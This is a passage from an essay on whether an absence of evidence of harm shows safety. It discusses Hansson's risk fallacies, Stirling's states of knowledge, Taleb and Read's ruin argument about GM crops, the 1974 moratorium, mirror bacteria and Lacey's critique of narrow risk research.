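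Anyone who infers that a risk is acceptable because nobody can detect it ignores this gap. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) calls this inference the ostrich's fallacy, one of ten errors it names. A 1996 statement by the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation safety specialists, came close to this fallacy, and *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) criticises it. The society advised against estimating risk numerically below certain doses of radiation, and said that the most likely outcome at those doses was no health effects. That may be true of low doses, but the lack of a detectable effect does not establish it.

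Hansson's figures show how large an undetected harm could be, but they are not evidence that any food causes one. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who reproduced parts of Hansson's essay, remarks in *Fallacies of risk* (2013) that each of his fallacies has a converse. The converse of the ostrich's fallacy is to treat a risk as unacceptable because nobody can rule it out. By Hansson's rule of thumb, no epidemiological study could rule out that ordinary bread kills one person in a thousand through heart disease.

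The related proof-seeking fallacy is to argue that nobody should act against something without scientific proof that it is dangerous. There may be plenty of evidence of harm that falls short of proof. Suppose a new protein resembles a known allergen, and antibodies from a few allergic patients bind to it in the laboratory. A developer could truthfully say that there was no proven harm, but not that there was no evidence of harm. Few parents would want the protein in baby food until somebody had investigated further.

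Hansson traces this fallacy to a difference between science and policy. Scientists try hard to avoid false positives because later research builds on the results they accept. Regulators may have more to fear from false negatives, such as judging a toxic substance harmless. Hansson therefore wants regulators to act on some evidence that is not yet strong enough for science to accept as established, though scientists should still judge its quality. He admits that this is hard to do consistently. A toxicologist who lowers the standard of proof for one result should in principle also lower it for all the biochemistry behind that result, which is too much for anyone to re-examine.

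Hansson suggests two ways to bridge the ethical gap. One is to learn how a substance acts in the body. Toxicologists can then sometimes predict an effect that is too small to observe, just as we know from physics that pouring hot water into a lake warms it, even if we can't measure the change. The other is to set the permitted exposure well below the level at which anyone can observe an effect. If the gap is a factor of 1,000, the limit should be 1,000 times lower than that level. This is feasible for a pesticide residue, but not for a whole food such as potatoes, which people eat in much larger amounts.

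### Why the probability formula stalls on unknown risks

When a search finds no harm, experts can use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of harm only if they know how likely the search was to detect that harm if it existed. For an allergy or a known toxin, they can work this out from the size of the trial or the sensitivity of the instrument. They cannot do so for a harm that nobody has described, because they do not know what it would look like, how long it would take to appear or whom it would affect.

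Let U be the hypothesis that a food causes some harm of a kind not yet described. Philosophers call such a hypothesis a catch-all. The probability of a clean result if U is true is an average over all the particular harms, U₁, U₂ and so on, that U covers:

P(not-E | U) = P(not-E | U₁) × P(U₁ | U) + P(not-E | U₂) × P(U₂ | U) + …

To fill in any of these terms, an analyst has to describe a harm, which then no longer belongs to U.

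An analyst can still guess how often the tests would detect an undescribed harm, but the conclusion depends on that guess. If the probability of such a harm (U) starts at 1% and the tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.1% if the tests would detect 90% of undescribed harms, but leaves it at 1% if they would detect only 5%. The clean result gives no reason to prefer either answer, though they differ by a factor of ten. The initial 1% was also a guess. Stephens proves that a failed search lowers the probability of a hypothesis, but the proof assumes that a positive result is more likely if the hypothesis is true, and nobody can check this for U.

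After a clean result, unknown risks make up a larger share of the remaining probability of harm, just as slow harms do after a short trial. This is one reason a developer with many clean results may fail to reassure critics who were always worried about harms the developer did not test for.

### What indirect evidence can do

Some evidence bears on harms that nobody has described, because it limits what any harm could be like. Physicists relied on such evidence when planning more powerful particle accelerators. Some feared that the new energies might create a form of matter that would absorb every atom of the earth. As Hansson recounts in his 2005 paper, observations showed that particles from space constantly strike the earth with the same or higher energies. If such collisions could destroy the planet, they would presumably have done so already.

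A similar argument sometimes applies to food. If gene editing gives a wheat plant the exact mutation found in an old variety that people have eaten for generations, the mutation's effects have had a long time to appear, including any that nobody has thought of. The argument does not cover effects that nobody would have noticed in the old variety, or accidental changes elsewhere in the plant's DNA. Knowing how the body processes a new substance can also help. If digestion quickly breaks a new protein into the same amino acids as any other protein, the protein has few ways left to cause harm of any kind.

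The record of similar products also provides some evidence. If 100 comparable new foods have been on sale for years and none has proved harmful, the rule of three suggests that at most about 3% of such foods are harmful in ways that would have come to light by then. But the rule assumes that the foods are independent, and if all 100 come from the same technique, they may share a flaw. It is also hard to decide which foods are comparable. Hansson notes that engineers can use accident statistics from earlier cars to predict how often an airbag will fail in a new model, but only if they have not changed the design much.

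Researchers can also use broad tests that don't look for a particular harm. They may weigh animals, examine their organs or count deaths from all causes. A study that finds no large rise in total deaths puts an upper limit on every fatal harm, including those nobody has imagined. But deaths from all causes are common, so a small increase is hard to see. By Hansson's rule of thumb, a food could raise the death rate by several percent without anyone being able to detect it. A test for one rare disease is much more sensitive, but only to that disease.

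Without such evidence, Hansson relies on informal judgement. He imagines an engineered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and would eventually replace it. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry, he thinks it would not be irrational to oppose the worm because of possible effects that nobody had thought of. But any decision might have unforeseen effects. Building a new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, and so might not building it.

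Hansson therefore asks whether acting involves much more uncertainty than not acting, as it does with the worm but not the bridge. He also asks whether the proposal is really new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that might not recover. On these criteria, an engineered potato with one extra protein is less worrying than the worm, because shops can stop selling the potato but nobody can recall the worms. A crop that can cross with wild relatives falls in between. The criteria do not produce a probability, though, and withdrawing a food does not undo the harm it has already caused.

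Giving too much weight to unknown dangers also has a drawback. In 1969, a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might spread until it replaced all natural water on earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson points out that if they had heeded the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments and might never have found this out.

### Stirling's four states of knowledge

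Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, divides incomplete knowledge more finely in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016). He asks how well people can characterise the possible outcomes and how well they can determine the probabilities. Knowledge of each may be sound or problematic, which gives four combinations.

| State | Knowledge of outcomes | Knowledge of probabilities | Example from food |
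|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sound | Sound | Salmonella from raw eggs, in a country with long records of cases |
| Uncertainty | Sound | Problematic | How many people will become allergic to a new protein |
| Ambiguity | Problematic, because people disagree about what counts as harm | Sound | A crop that leaves fewer weeds, which helps farmers but deprives birds of seeds |
| Ignorance | Problematic | Problematic | BSE when the first cattle fell ill |

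A hidden risk counts as risk if researchers have a firm basis for its probability, and as uncertainty if they don't. An unknown risk counts as ignorance. Under ambiguity, everyone may agree about what a crop does and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Stirling (2009), in *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos*, notes that people judge GM foods by ecological, agronomic, economic and social criteria as well as by safety. Looking for evidence of harm cannot settle which of these criteria should count, so "no evidence of harm" may be true by one person's criteria and false by another's.

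Twelve experts who advised the British government on GM crops compared six ways of farming, from organic methods to GM crops under voluntary controls, and ranked them very differently. Stirling (2015) presented an analysis of their judgements to the European Food Safety Authority in *Looking to the Future of Food Governance*. Yet advisory committees, Stirling observes, usually present their collective opinion as a single precise recommendation.

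Stirling argues that conventional risk assessment, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, works only in the state he calls risk. In the other three states, he considers it irrational to insist on a single figure. He accepts that under uncertainty people can estimate probabilities subjectively and analyse them systematically. But several estimates may be equally reasonable, so he wants analysts to report the whole range. An analyst using Bayes' theorem can do this easily, for example by reporting the chance of harm after a clean test for a prior of 10% and for a prior of 50%. Stirling's objection is stronger under ignorance, where the ends of the range would also be guesses. But a regulator deciding whether to approve a food must still judge whether harm is likely enough to matter, even if nobody writes down a number.

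Stirling recommends responding to ignorance by monitoring, keeping decisions reversible and maintaining a diversity of options. These measures can work even if no one predicts the harm. The first of twelve lessons that the European Environment Agency drew from historical cases of harm was likewise to acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as to uncertainty and risk. Engineers have long used safety factors and multiple barriers. Hansson (2009) argues in *From the casino to the jungle* that these manage uncertainty better than probability calculations alone. A factory owner may install sprinklers even though the calculated risk of fire is tiny, because the calculation may have left out a cause. A food company might similarly keep records of where each batch went, so that it can recall the food quickly for any reason.

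### A matter of degree

Stirling describes his four states as a heuristic, not a taxonomy, and says they usually occur together. *Uncertainty in and around biophysical modelling*, a paper on digital agriculture, likewise describes a wide spectrum between "unknown unknowns" and settled knowledge. There is no sharp line between hidden and unknown risks either, because people can describe a harm more or less specifically.

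An engineered potato might contain too much solanine, one of the potato's main natural toxins, and a chemist can state the detection probability for that quite precisely. The chemist can also make a fair estimate for natural toxins in general, since most of the important ones are familiar. For harmful compounds of any sort, the chemist could profile the whole potato and find many differences from its parent, but would often not know which of them mattered. For harm of any kind, an estimate would be little more than a guess. The detection probability becomes harder to state as the suspected harm becomes less specific, and there is no obvious point at which the risk stops being hidden and becomes unknown.

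A risk can also change from unknown to hidden. Stirling uses BSE as an example of ignorance because experts at first failed to see what was possible, rather than miscalculating the odds of a recognised danger. That is a fair description of the time before cattle fell ill. But once officials were telling the public that there was no evidence that BSE harmed people, they had identified the possible harm themselves. From then on, the risk was hidden by the disease's long incubation. Officials could have asked how likely their surveillance was to have revealed human cases by that date, and calling the risk unknown at that stage would excuse them for not asking.

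Hansson stresses that the distinction between risk and uncertainty depends on the situation of the person judging, and Stirling includes "wilful blinkers" among the sources of ignorance. A harm that a food regulator calls unforeseeable may be familiar to vets or allergists the regulator never consulted. If an allergist can describe the reaction to look for, researchers can design a trial for it and use the rule of three to decide how many volunteers to recruit.

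## The dispute over whether unknown harms justify a ban

Nobody can design a trial for a harm that nobody has imagined, and some writers conclude that society should not take the risk at all. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes the best-known argument of this kind. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare events, Rupert Read is a philosopher, and Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam work on mathematics and complex systems. They want severe limits on engineered crops, although nobody has observed the catastrophe they fear. Sven Ove Hansson also warns against treating undetected risks as acceptable, but he thinks bare possibilities of this kind can be cited against anything.

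### Versions of the precautionary principle

Both sides appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a danger. The most influential wording is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Somebody still has to identify such a threat, and the measures must be worth their cost.

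In 2000 the European Commission added that there must be "reasonable grounds for concern", and that a scientific risk assessment should determine whether there are. Hansson (2019), in *A Science-Informed Ethics for Agricultural Biotechnology*, concludes from such documents that the official principle is narrower than people often assume. On this reading, governments should act on evidence that is weak but scientifically valid, but they need not act on hunches.

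Taleb and his co-authors use a stronger rule. If an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment, it "should not be taken in the absence of scientific near-certainty about its safety". The burden of proof falls on the people who propose the action. The rule applies only to extreme cases, in which the harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible.

Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objects that this changes both the letter and the spirit of the principle. The Rio wording allows a government to act against a danger that is still uncertain, whereas the new wording stops a developer from acting while safety is uncertain. Tagliabue is right about the difference, but a new rule may still be good if the argument for it is sound.

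### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues start by distinguishing harm from ruin, which they define as a loss from which no recovery is possible. A gambler who has lost everything, for example, cannot keep playing to win it back. The extinction of a species is also ruin, and the extreme case is the end of all life. For harms that stay local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would even use it for small-scale nuclear power, because scientists have studied the risks of reactors extensively and an accident damages only one region.

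Small chances of ruin also accumulate. If each of n independent exposures has a probability p of causing ruin, the probability that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, a hundred exposures give about a 1% chance of ruin. The chance rises to about 63% after 10,000 exposures (1 − 0.9999^10,000) and above 99% after 50,000. Someone who accepts the first exposure because the risk is tiny has the same reason to accept the next one, so the authors say that society should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

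The third step is about how much past safety can reveal. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so a sample of a few hundred people shows fairly well how much human weight varies. Wealth is different, because one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the sample combined, and a sample without a billionaire is misleading. Statisticians say that weight has thin tails and wealth has fat ones. The authors think that harm in closely connected systems has fat tails, and they cite the 2008 financial crash as an example. Data from the 1980s onwards had shown stability, which reassured people who relied on them.

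They argue that engineered crops belong to a closely connected system. Pollen can carry new genes to wild relatives, and nobody can get the genes back. Farmers grow the same crop over huge areas, and processed foods take it to almost everyone. In 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were engineered. When a traditional farmer bred a bad variety, it failed locally and died out, but a mistake in an engineered crop could spread worldwide before anybody noticed. They conclude that developers must show the absence of harm, and that no benefit can make up for the risk. They compare growing GM crops to avert famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

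### The reply to "nothing has happened so far"

Defenders of GM crops point out that the world has grown them for years without disaster. Taleb and his co-authors return to their Russian roulette analogy, replying that one player's survival doesn't show that the game is safe.

Probability theory supports them when the chance of ruin is small. Suppose someone thinks a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, and spins the cylinder before each pull of the trigger. One harmless click lowers the probability that the gun is loaded from 50% to 45%, and ten clicks lower it to 14%. If the gun had 10,000 chambers, ten clicks would leave the probability at almost exactly 50%. By the rule of three, rejecting a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless trials. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Read also argues that twenty years of GM crops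 is a very short time for an ecosystem, and that people took much longer to discover the dangers of cigarettes and trans fats.

The reply weakens one argument for safety but doesn't show that there is any danger. Ten clicks from a gun with 10,000 chambers are not evidence that it holds a bullet. The reply is also weak when the risk is not tiny. If one new crop in ten caused a quick disaster, the chance of growing a hundred of them without a disaster would be about 0.003%, so a clean record would almost rule out a risk that high.

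The authors themselves rely on a clean record. They say the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so the risk of ruin from ordinary natural changes is practically zero. That record is far longer than the one for GM crops. But if life had ended, nobody would be here to check the record, so people would observe a record of survival no matter how dangerous nature had been.

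### Do the small chances add up?

The formula for accumulation assumes that each exposure has the same chance of causing ruin and that the exposures are independent. The table shows how the total chance of ruin changes under other assumptions, with the first crop's chance fixed at 1 in 10,000.

| Number of new crops | Same chance each time, all independent | One flaw that all the crops share or none has | Each crop 1% less risky than the last |
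|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If the danger lies in the technique itself, either all the crops are dangerous or none are, and growing more of them does not raise the probability of ruin. If the risks are independent, ruin is certain in the long run only when the sum of the separate chances grows without limit. That sum may level off if breeders learn from experience. The conclusion that ruin is inevitable therefore depends on an assumption about crops as well as on a theorem, though Taleb and his co-authors could fairly answer that nobody knows whether the chances are falling.

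These refinements would not reassure anyone who believed the starting figure, because even a 1% chance of ending all life is appalling. The starting figure therefore matters more than how the risk accumulates. The authors offered that figure, one in ten thousand, as an illustration and did not derive it from anything about crops.

Steven Novella raised another objection in NeuroLogica Blog's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He compared introducing GM crops to falling one foot many times, which does not add up to a fall of a hundred feet. This does not refute the formula, because the formula adds up chances, not injuries. But Taleb and his co-authors agree that small injuries do not accumulate in a system that can recover. They give the example of a coffee cup, which survives millions of small earthquakes but would break in one large one. If a crop can do only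 local damage, its chance of causing global ruin is zero, and planting more such crops does not raise it.

### Infinite costs

The claim that no benefit can outweigh the risk depends on treating ruin as infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss. But a ban also has some chance of leading to ruin. Without better crops, for instance, a famine might start a war that escalates. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't rank them.

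Novella would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the earth for an experiment that might give everyone cheap, clean energy. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, distrusts arguments from "the burden of proof" because they resemble a bet in which people look at only one side. One of Gelman's readers doubted that the benefits of GM crops are any more bounded than the harms.

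Taleb and his co-authors do not consistently treat ruin as an infinite loss. They say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30 is little worry, yet an infinite loss multiplied by either number is still infinite. They must therefore be ignoring probabilities below some threshold, and somebody has to judge whether the probability that engineered crops cause ruin is above it.

Treating ruin as an enormous but finite loss avoids these problems. Suppose ruin means the loss of ten billion lives. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin is then an expected loss of a million lives, which few crops could justify. A one-in-a-trillion chance is an expected loss of a hundredth of a life. Counting future generations would raise both figures in the same proportion. This version still supports strong precautions against a plausible route to ruin, but it no longer forbids something merely because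 ruin is conceivable. It also keeps the idea Gelman found most valuable in the argument, that risks which strike everybody at once, such as asteroids and world wars, need different treatment from car crashes.

### Could an engineered crop cause global ruin?

Biologists have mostly disputed that such a route exists. The Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, takes the feared disaster to be that the whole world plants one highly desirable crop and a disease then wipes it out. The group points out that no plant species grows everywhere. Breeders have to adapt each variety to local temperatures, soils and day lengths, which takes far more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Few if any strains of plant disease grow worldwide, and farmers can spray their fields while breeders develop resistant varieties. Tagliabue adds that maize syrup, oil and starch are the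 same whether or not the maize was engineered.

The biologist Trevor Charles asked Taleb and his co-authors for examples of how a local harm could become global. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) compared ecosystems with banks, power grids and epidemics, where failures pass from one connected part to the next. It also cited a report that documents engineered plants spreading outside farms. The report is evidence that the genes can travel, but not that they would do catastrophic damage. Novella notes that even invasive species, which he considers much more dangerous than GM crops, can devastate an ecosystem without ending it, because a new balance develops.

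The authors also argued that biological detail is irrelevant. Nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette, they wrote, even though carpentry goes into making the wheel. Gelman liked the comparison, but some of the blog's readers replied that a carpenter is useful to anyone who wants to know whether the wheel is fair. The readers' argument is stronger, because the rules of roulette fix the odds in advance, whereas only biology can show whether a crop could cause ruin at all. Taleb comes close to accepting this in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, which lists the objections he would count as rational. One is to show that the activity has no systemic effects, and the claim that no crop can grow everywhere is an objection of that kind.

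The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016) quotes a critic who complains that the authors assume biotech crops will produce ruin, "then trivially predict a GMO apocalypse". That is unfair to the first half of their paper, but it reasonably describes how they get from ruin in general to crops in particular. In an extract in the Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, the risk writer David Ropeik observes that none of the studies the authors cite points to ruin. The authors do raise specific health questions, such as whether crops that tolerate weedkiller leave more of it in food. If they do, this could matter a great deal to the people who eat the food, but it would not make the end of life on earth any more likely. Questions like this belong to ordinary risk assessment, which also takes benefits into account.

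### Is engineering different in kind from breeding?

Taleb and his co-authors also need a reason to ban engineered crops but not conventional ones, and they point to how each is developed. In their account, breeders make small changes and try them out locally over many generations, so most mistakes disappear before they spread. Engineers aim at a particular result and can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, which no amount of selection would do.

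Hansson replies that genes sometimes cross between species in nature. Sweet potatoes contain genes from *Agrobacterium*, the same bacterium that genetic engineers use. Conventional breeding has also done lasting damage. Sugar beet crossed with wild sea beet and produced a weed that has been costly for European growers. The original wild coconut palm is extinct because hybrids with the domesticated palm replaced it. By the authors' own definition, that was ruin for one variety of plant.

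When Charles pressed them on the definition of a GMO, the authors cited a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences ranking of twelve breeding methods by how likely they are to cause unintended effects. The authors point out that three of the four riskiest methods involve engineering. But the riskiest is mutation breeding, in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Using *Agrobacterium* to move a gene from a close relative ranks as less risky than an ordinary cross between closely related species. The authors answer that the ranking concerns genetic effects, and that they care more about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems. They may be right that ranking by those effects would change the order, but they offer no other ranking.

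Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues now say on their project page for *The Precautionary Principle* that by GMOs they mean only transgenics, plants that have received a gene by transfer, and that the paper is under revision. The narrower claim would presumably leave out many gene-edited plants. It also makes Tagliabue's examples harder to answer. Farmers can buy maize that tolerates one weedkiller because of an inserted gene, or maize that tolerates a different one because of a mutation that breeders induced. It is hard to see why only the first could ruin the planet.

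A better argument is that a fast rollout gives people less time to notice a mistake before it reaches everybody. Engineered varieties, Read notes, went from nothing to almost the whole of some major crops, including maize, within fifteen to twenty years. Tagliabue objects that breeders cross each engineered trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties, so fields are less uniform than they seem. That reduces the danger from a disease that attacks one variety, but not from a fault in the trait, which all the varieties share. But the worry about speed applies to any popular new variety, and it is a reason to introduce varieties gradually and keep others in cultivation rather than to ban a technique. Taleb and his co-authors themselves recommend barriers that keep mistakes local.

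### Hansson on mere possibilities

Hansson's main objection, which would apply even if the biology were less clear, is that people can argue from possible dangers both for and against almost anything. Any food might have a serious undiscovered long-term effect, but so might whatever a person would eat instead. The possibility therefore gives no guidance about what to eat. Two of Gelman's readers illustrated the same problem with GM crops. One imagined that the crops might set off events that killed off the bees, and the other imagined that they might save the bees from imminent extinction.

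Hansson calls these mere possibility arguments. A government that acted on them would have to act on every rumour, so anyone could influence it by inventing a frightening story. It would also have to ban chemistry, since a new compound might conceivably set off a reaction that destroyed the ozone layer.

The objection is strongest when the alternatives are equally familiar. If bread and rice are equally likely to have an undiscovered harm, that possibility is no reason to choose one over the other. It may be a reason when one food is new. People have eaten bread for thousands of years, which limits how bad its undiscovered effects could be, and an unfamiliar protein has no such record. Under Hansson's own earlier criteria, novelty, wide spread and disturbance of a complex system are reasons to take unknown dangers more seriously. So a critic of a new food can say more than that harm is possible,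 but has to explain why the new food is more likely than the old one to have undiscovered harms.

In *How to be Cautious but Open to Learning* (2016), Hansson argues that precautions should target dangers for which there is credible scientific evidence, even if it is not conclusive. Governments should then tighten the precautions if the danger turns out to be greater than expected, and relax them if it is smaller. His 2019 paper gives the example of blood donation. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from donating blood, because there was no adequate way to detect HIV in it. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary. Many countries shortened it to twelve months, but others kept it. Hansson thinks most laws on GM crops are similarly out of date.

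He thinks people who take even a small risk should get something for it, so he would set a stricter limit for a crop that only looks nicer than for one that reduces insecticide use. He wants regulators to judge each crop by its traits, and he criticises the European system for assessing a GM crop's risks but not its benefits.

### The 1974 moratorium

Hansson's model of good precaution comes from the beginnings of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two types of experiment until they had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Scientists complied, used the pause to investigate, and concluded that they understood the dangers well enough to manage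 them with suitable safeguards. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed on the safeguards and ended the moratorium.

Twenty years later, Berg and the biologist Maxine Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of such experiments without incident, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. This argument also relies on a lack of known harm, but it is much stronger than the one based on a few dozen crops. If each experiment had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a visible disaster, the chance of a million experiments without one would be about e^−100, which is effectively zero. The Russian roulette reply does not work against a record that long, but it could still apply to slow or unnoticed harms, and to releases into open fields, where there are no laboratory safeguards.

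The episode fits Hansson's rule less well than he suggests. He is sure the moratorium was justified, but says most of the fears behind it were not about specific, well-defined risks. People were worried because they knew so little about what they were doing. If that was enough to justify a pause in 1974, precaution does not always require credible evidence of a particular danger. The pause was easy to justify because it was narrow and temporary and gave researchers time to find out whether the fears were sound. A ban that lasts until developers are nearly certain of safety has no comparable end point.

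### When the evidence may come too late

In 1975, researchers could resume work in sealed laboratories and stop again if something went wrong. Once an organism reproduces in the wild, stopping the work may not stop its spread. The best reply to Hansson is therefore that credible grounds for concern may appear only after an irreversible release. Taleb and his co-authors say that evidence of ruin comes too late by definition.

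That is true if the evidence is the ruin itself, but scientists can have evidence about how an organism would feed, spread and escape its enemies before anybody makes it. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist, are one example.

Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). At the time, the researchers could have accurately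 said that there was no evidence of harm from mirror cells.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to make them. They included some who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group had at first doubted that there was a major risk. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out the danger in steps:

- **Food.** Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and such nutrients are common in nature and inside animals. A mirror version could live on them too.
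- **Infection.** Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that immune cells rely on, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
- **Spread.** The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

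The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis necessarily uncertain. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* reports that one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively. Nobody has tested the whole sequence of events, and a mirror bacterium might grow too poorly to matter. But each step is based on what scientists know about existing bacteria and molecules, so other researchers can check it. The Parrott Lab looked for a comparable sequence leading from an engineered crop to global ruin and found that most of the steps were missing.

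The recommendation shifts the burden of proof, much as Taleb and his co-authors would. Adamala and her colleagues think nobody should create mirror life, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A bacterium that needed an artificial nutrient might evolve to live without it, and once somebody had built the bacterium, others could fairly easily remove the safeguard. However, the grounds for the recommendation are the kind Hansson asks for, and they came from specialists in fields such as immunology and microbial ecology, whose knowledge would be irrelevant if the roulette comparison held. The scientists also weighed the benefits, which they considered small because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. They want no new restrictions on most of that chemistry.

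The warning also partly addresses the worry that evidence will arrive too late. Researchers can learn more about the danger without creating it by studying how the immune system reacts to single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. There is still time for this research. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to thirty years.

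The warning has won wide support. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the 38, as saying in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that description. Researchers, funders and policymakers have signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The 38 do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. However, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention will require the cooperation of the major scientific powers, especially China.

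The case of mirror bacteria therefore supports the view of Taleb and his co-authors that a society need not wait for observed harm before it forbids something. It also supports Hansson's view, because people were persuaded by a mechanism that others could examine. But it shows a weakness in Hansson's rule, which is that credible grounds for stopping exist only if somebody has looked for them. A few scientists had considered the dangers earlier, but nobody completed a thorough analysis until 2024, five years after the American grants. If the work of building the organism had gone faster, someone might have finished it before there were credible grounds for stopping. For anything that is both very new and able to reproduce in the wild, Hansson's rule therefore needs to include a duty to investigate before release. The 1974 moratorium met that condition because the people who wanted to do the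 experiments also examined the risks.

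## How the choice of research decides which harms can be found

A duty to investigate before release does not specify what to investigate. Suppose a company develops a soybean that survives a weedkiller. A chemist can compare the bean's nutrients and toxins with those of its parent, and a toxicologist can feed it to rats for three months. Neither test will show whether weeds in the fields are becoming resistant to the weedkiller, or whether small farmers can afford the seed. If nobody else investigates, the company can truthfully say that there is no evidence of either harm. But the tests had almost no chance of detecting these harms, so the lack of evidence should not change anyone's opinion about whether they are occurring.

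Some philosophers of science conclude that an absence of evidence results partly from what researchers and their funders choose to study. These philosophers disagree about whose choices have most distorted the debate over engineered crops.

### Lacey on crops and their farming systems

In *A View of Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance*, the philosopher Hugh Lacey (2020) argues that a narrow idea of scientific method can cause ignorance. He disputes a claim he labels "no risk", which holds that engineered crops have done no significant harm and pose no significant risk to health or the environment that regulation cannot manage. He accepts that a failed search for harm could support this claim if researchers had done enough research of the appropriate kind, but he disagrees with the claim's defenders about which kind is appropriate.

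Most laboratory science explains things by their underlying structure and the laws that govern it, and leaves out their social and often their ecological surroundings. Lacey calls this a decontextualising strategy. A molecular biologist who uses it to study engineered maize records the plant's genes and proteins, but not who owns the seed or which chemicals the farmer has to buy with it. Lacey considers such research extraordinarily fruitful. He objects only to treating it as the whole of science, because researchers can also use what he calls a context-sensitive strategy, following a crop through farms and markets and testing their claims against evidence.

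Lacey argues that some harms come from the way people grow, sell and regulate a crop. Standard risk assessments rely on laboratory work and small field studies, and consider only physical, chemical and biological causes, so they would miss such harms even if they existed. Anyone who declares a crop safe from these assessments alone has judged that the omitted harms need not count. That is a value judgement, and Lacey thinks scientists have no special competence to make it. Nobody has to intend the resulting ignorance, which Kourany and Carrier (2020) classify as "passive construction" in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, the volume that contains Lacey's essay.

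Resistant weeds are a clearer example than most of Lacey's own. Farmers who grew crops that tolerate glyphosate, the main ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, sprayed it over their fields. This killed the susceptible weeds and left the resistant ones to spread. Millstein (2015), in *GMOs?*, reports that in 2012 the Weed Science Society of America listed 22 resistant species in the United States, and that Dow AgroSciences put the affected area at 100 million acres. No test of a single plant would have shown this harm, because it depended on how many farmers used the same chemical and for how long. People predicted it by applying ordinary evolutionary theory to whole fields, although Monsanto denied that it would happen.

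Lacey agrees that standard tests could also look for weedkiller residues in food, but complains that the assessments behind actual approvals rarely did. Other harms he lists, such as the displacement of rural workers and the control of the food supply by a few corporations, require social research. They are also harder to attribute to engineering, since Lacey says that engineered crops share some of these risks with other farming that depends on machinery and bought supplies. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare regions that adopted engineered seed with similar regions that adopted modern conventional seed.

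Defenders of engineered food can rightly reply that, apart from the residues, little of this affects whether the food is safe to eat. If the tests were good, Lacey's argument is consistent with the claim "there is no evidence that this maize harms the people who eat it". But it undermines the broader claim that there is no evidence of harm from engineered crops, when people have only looked for evidence of harm from eating them.

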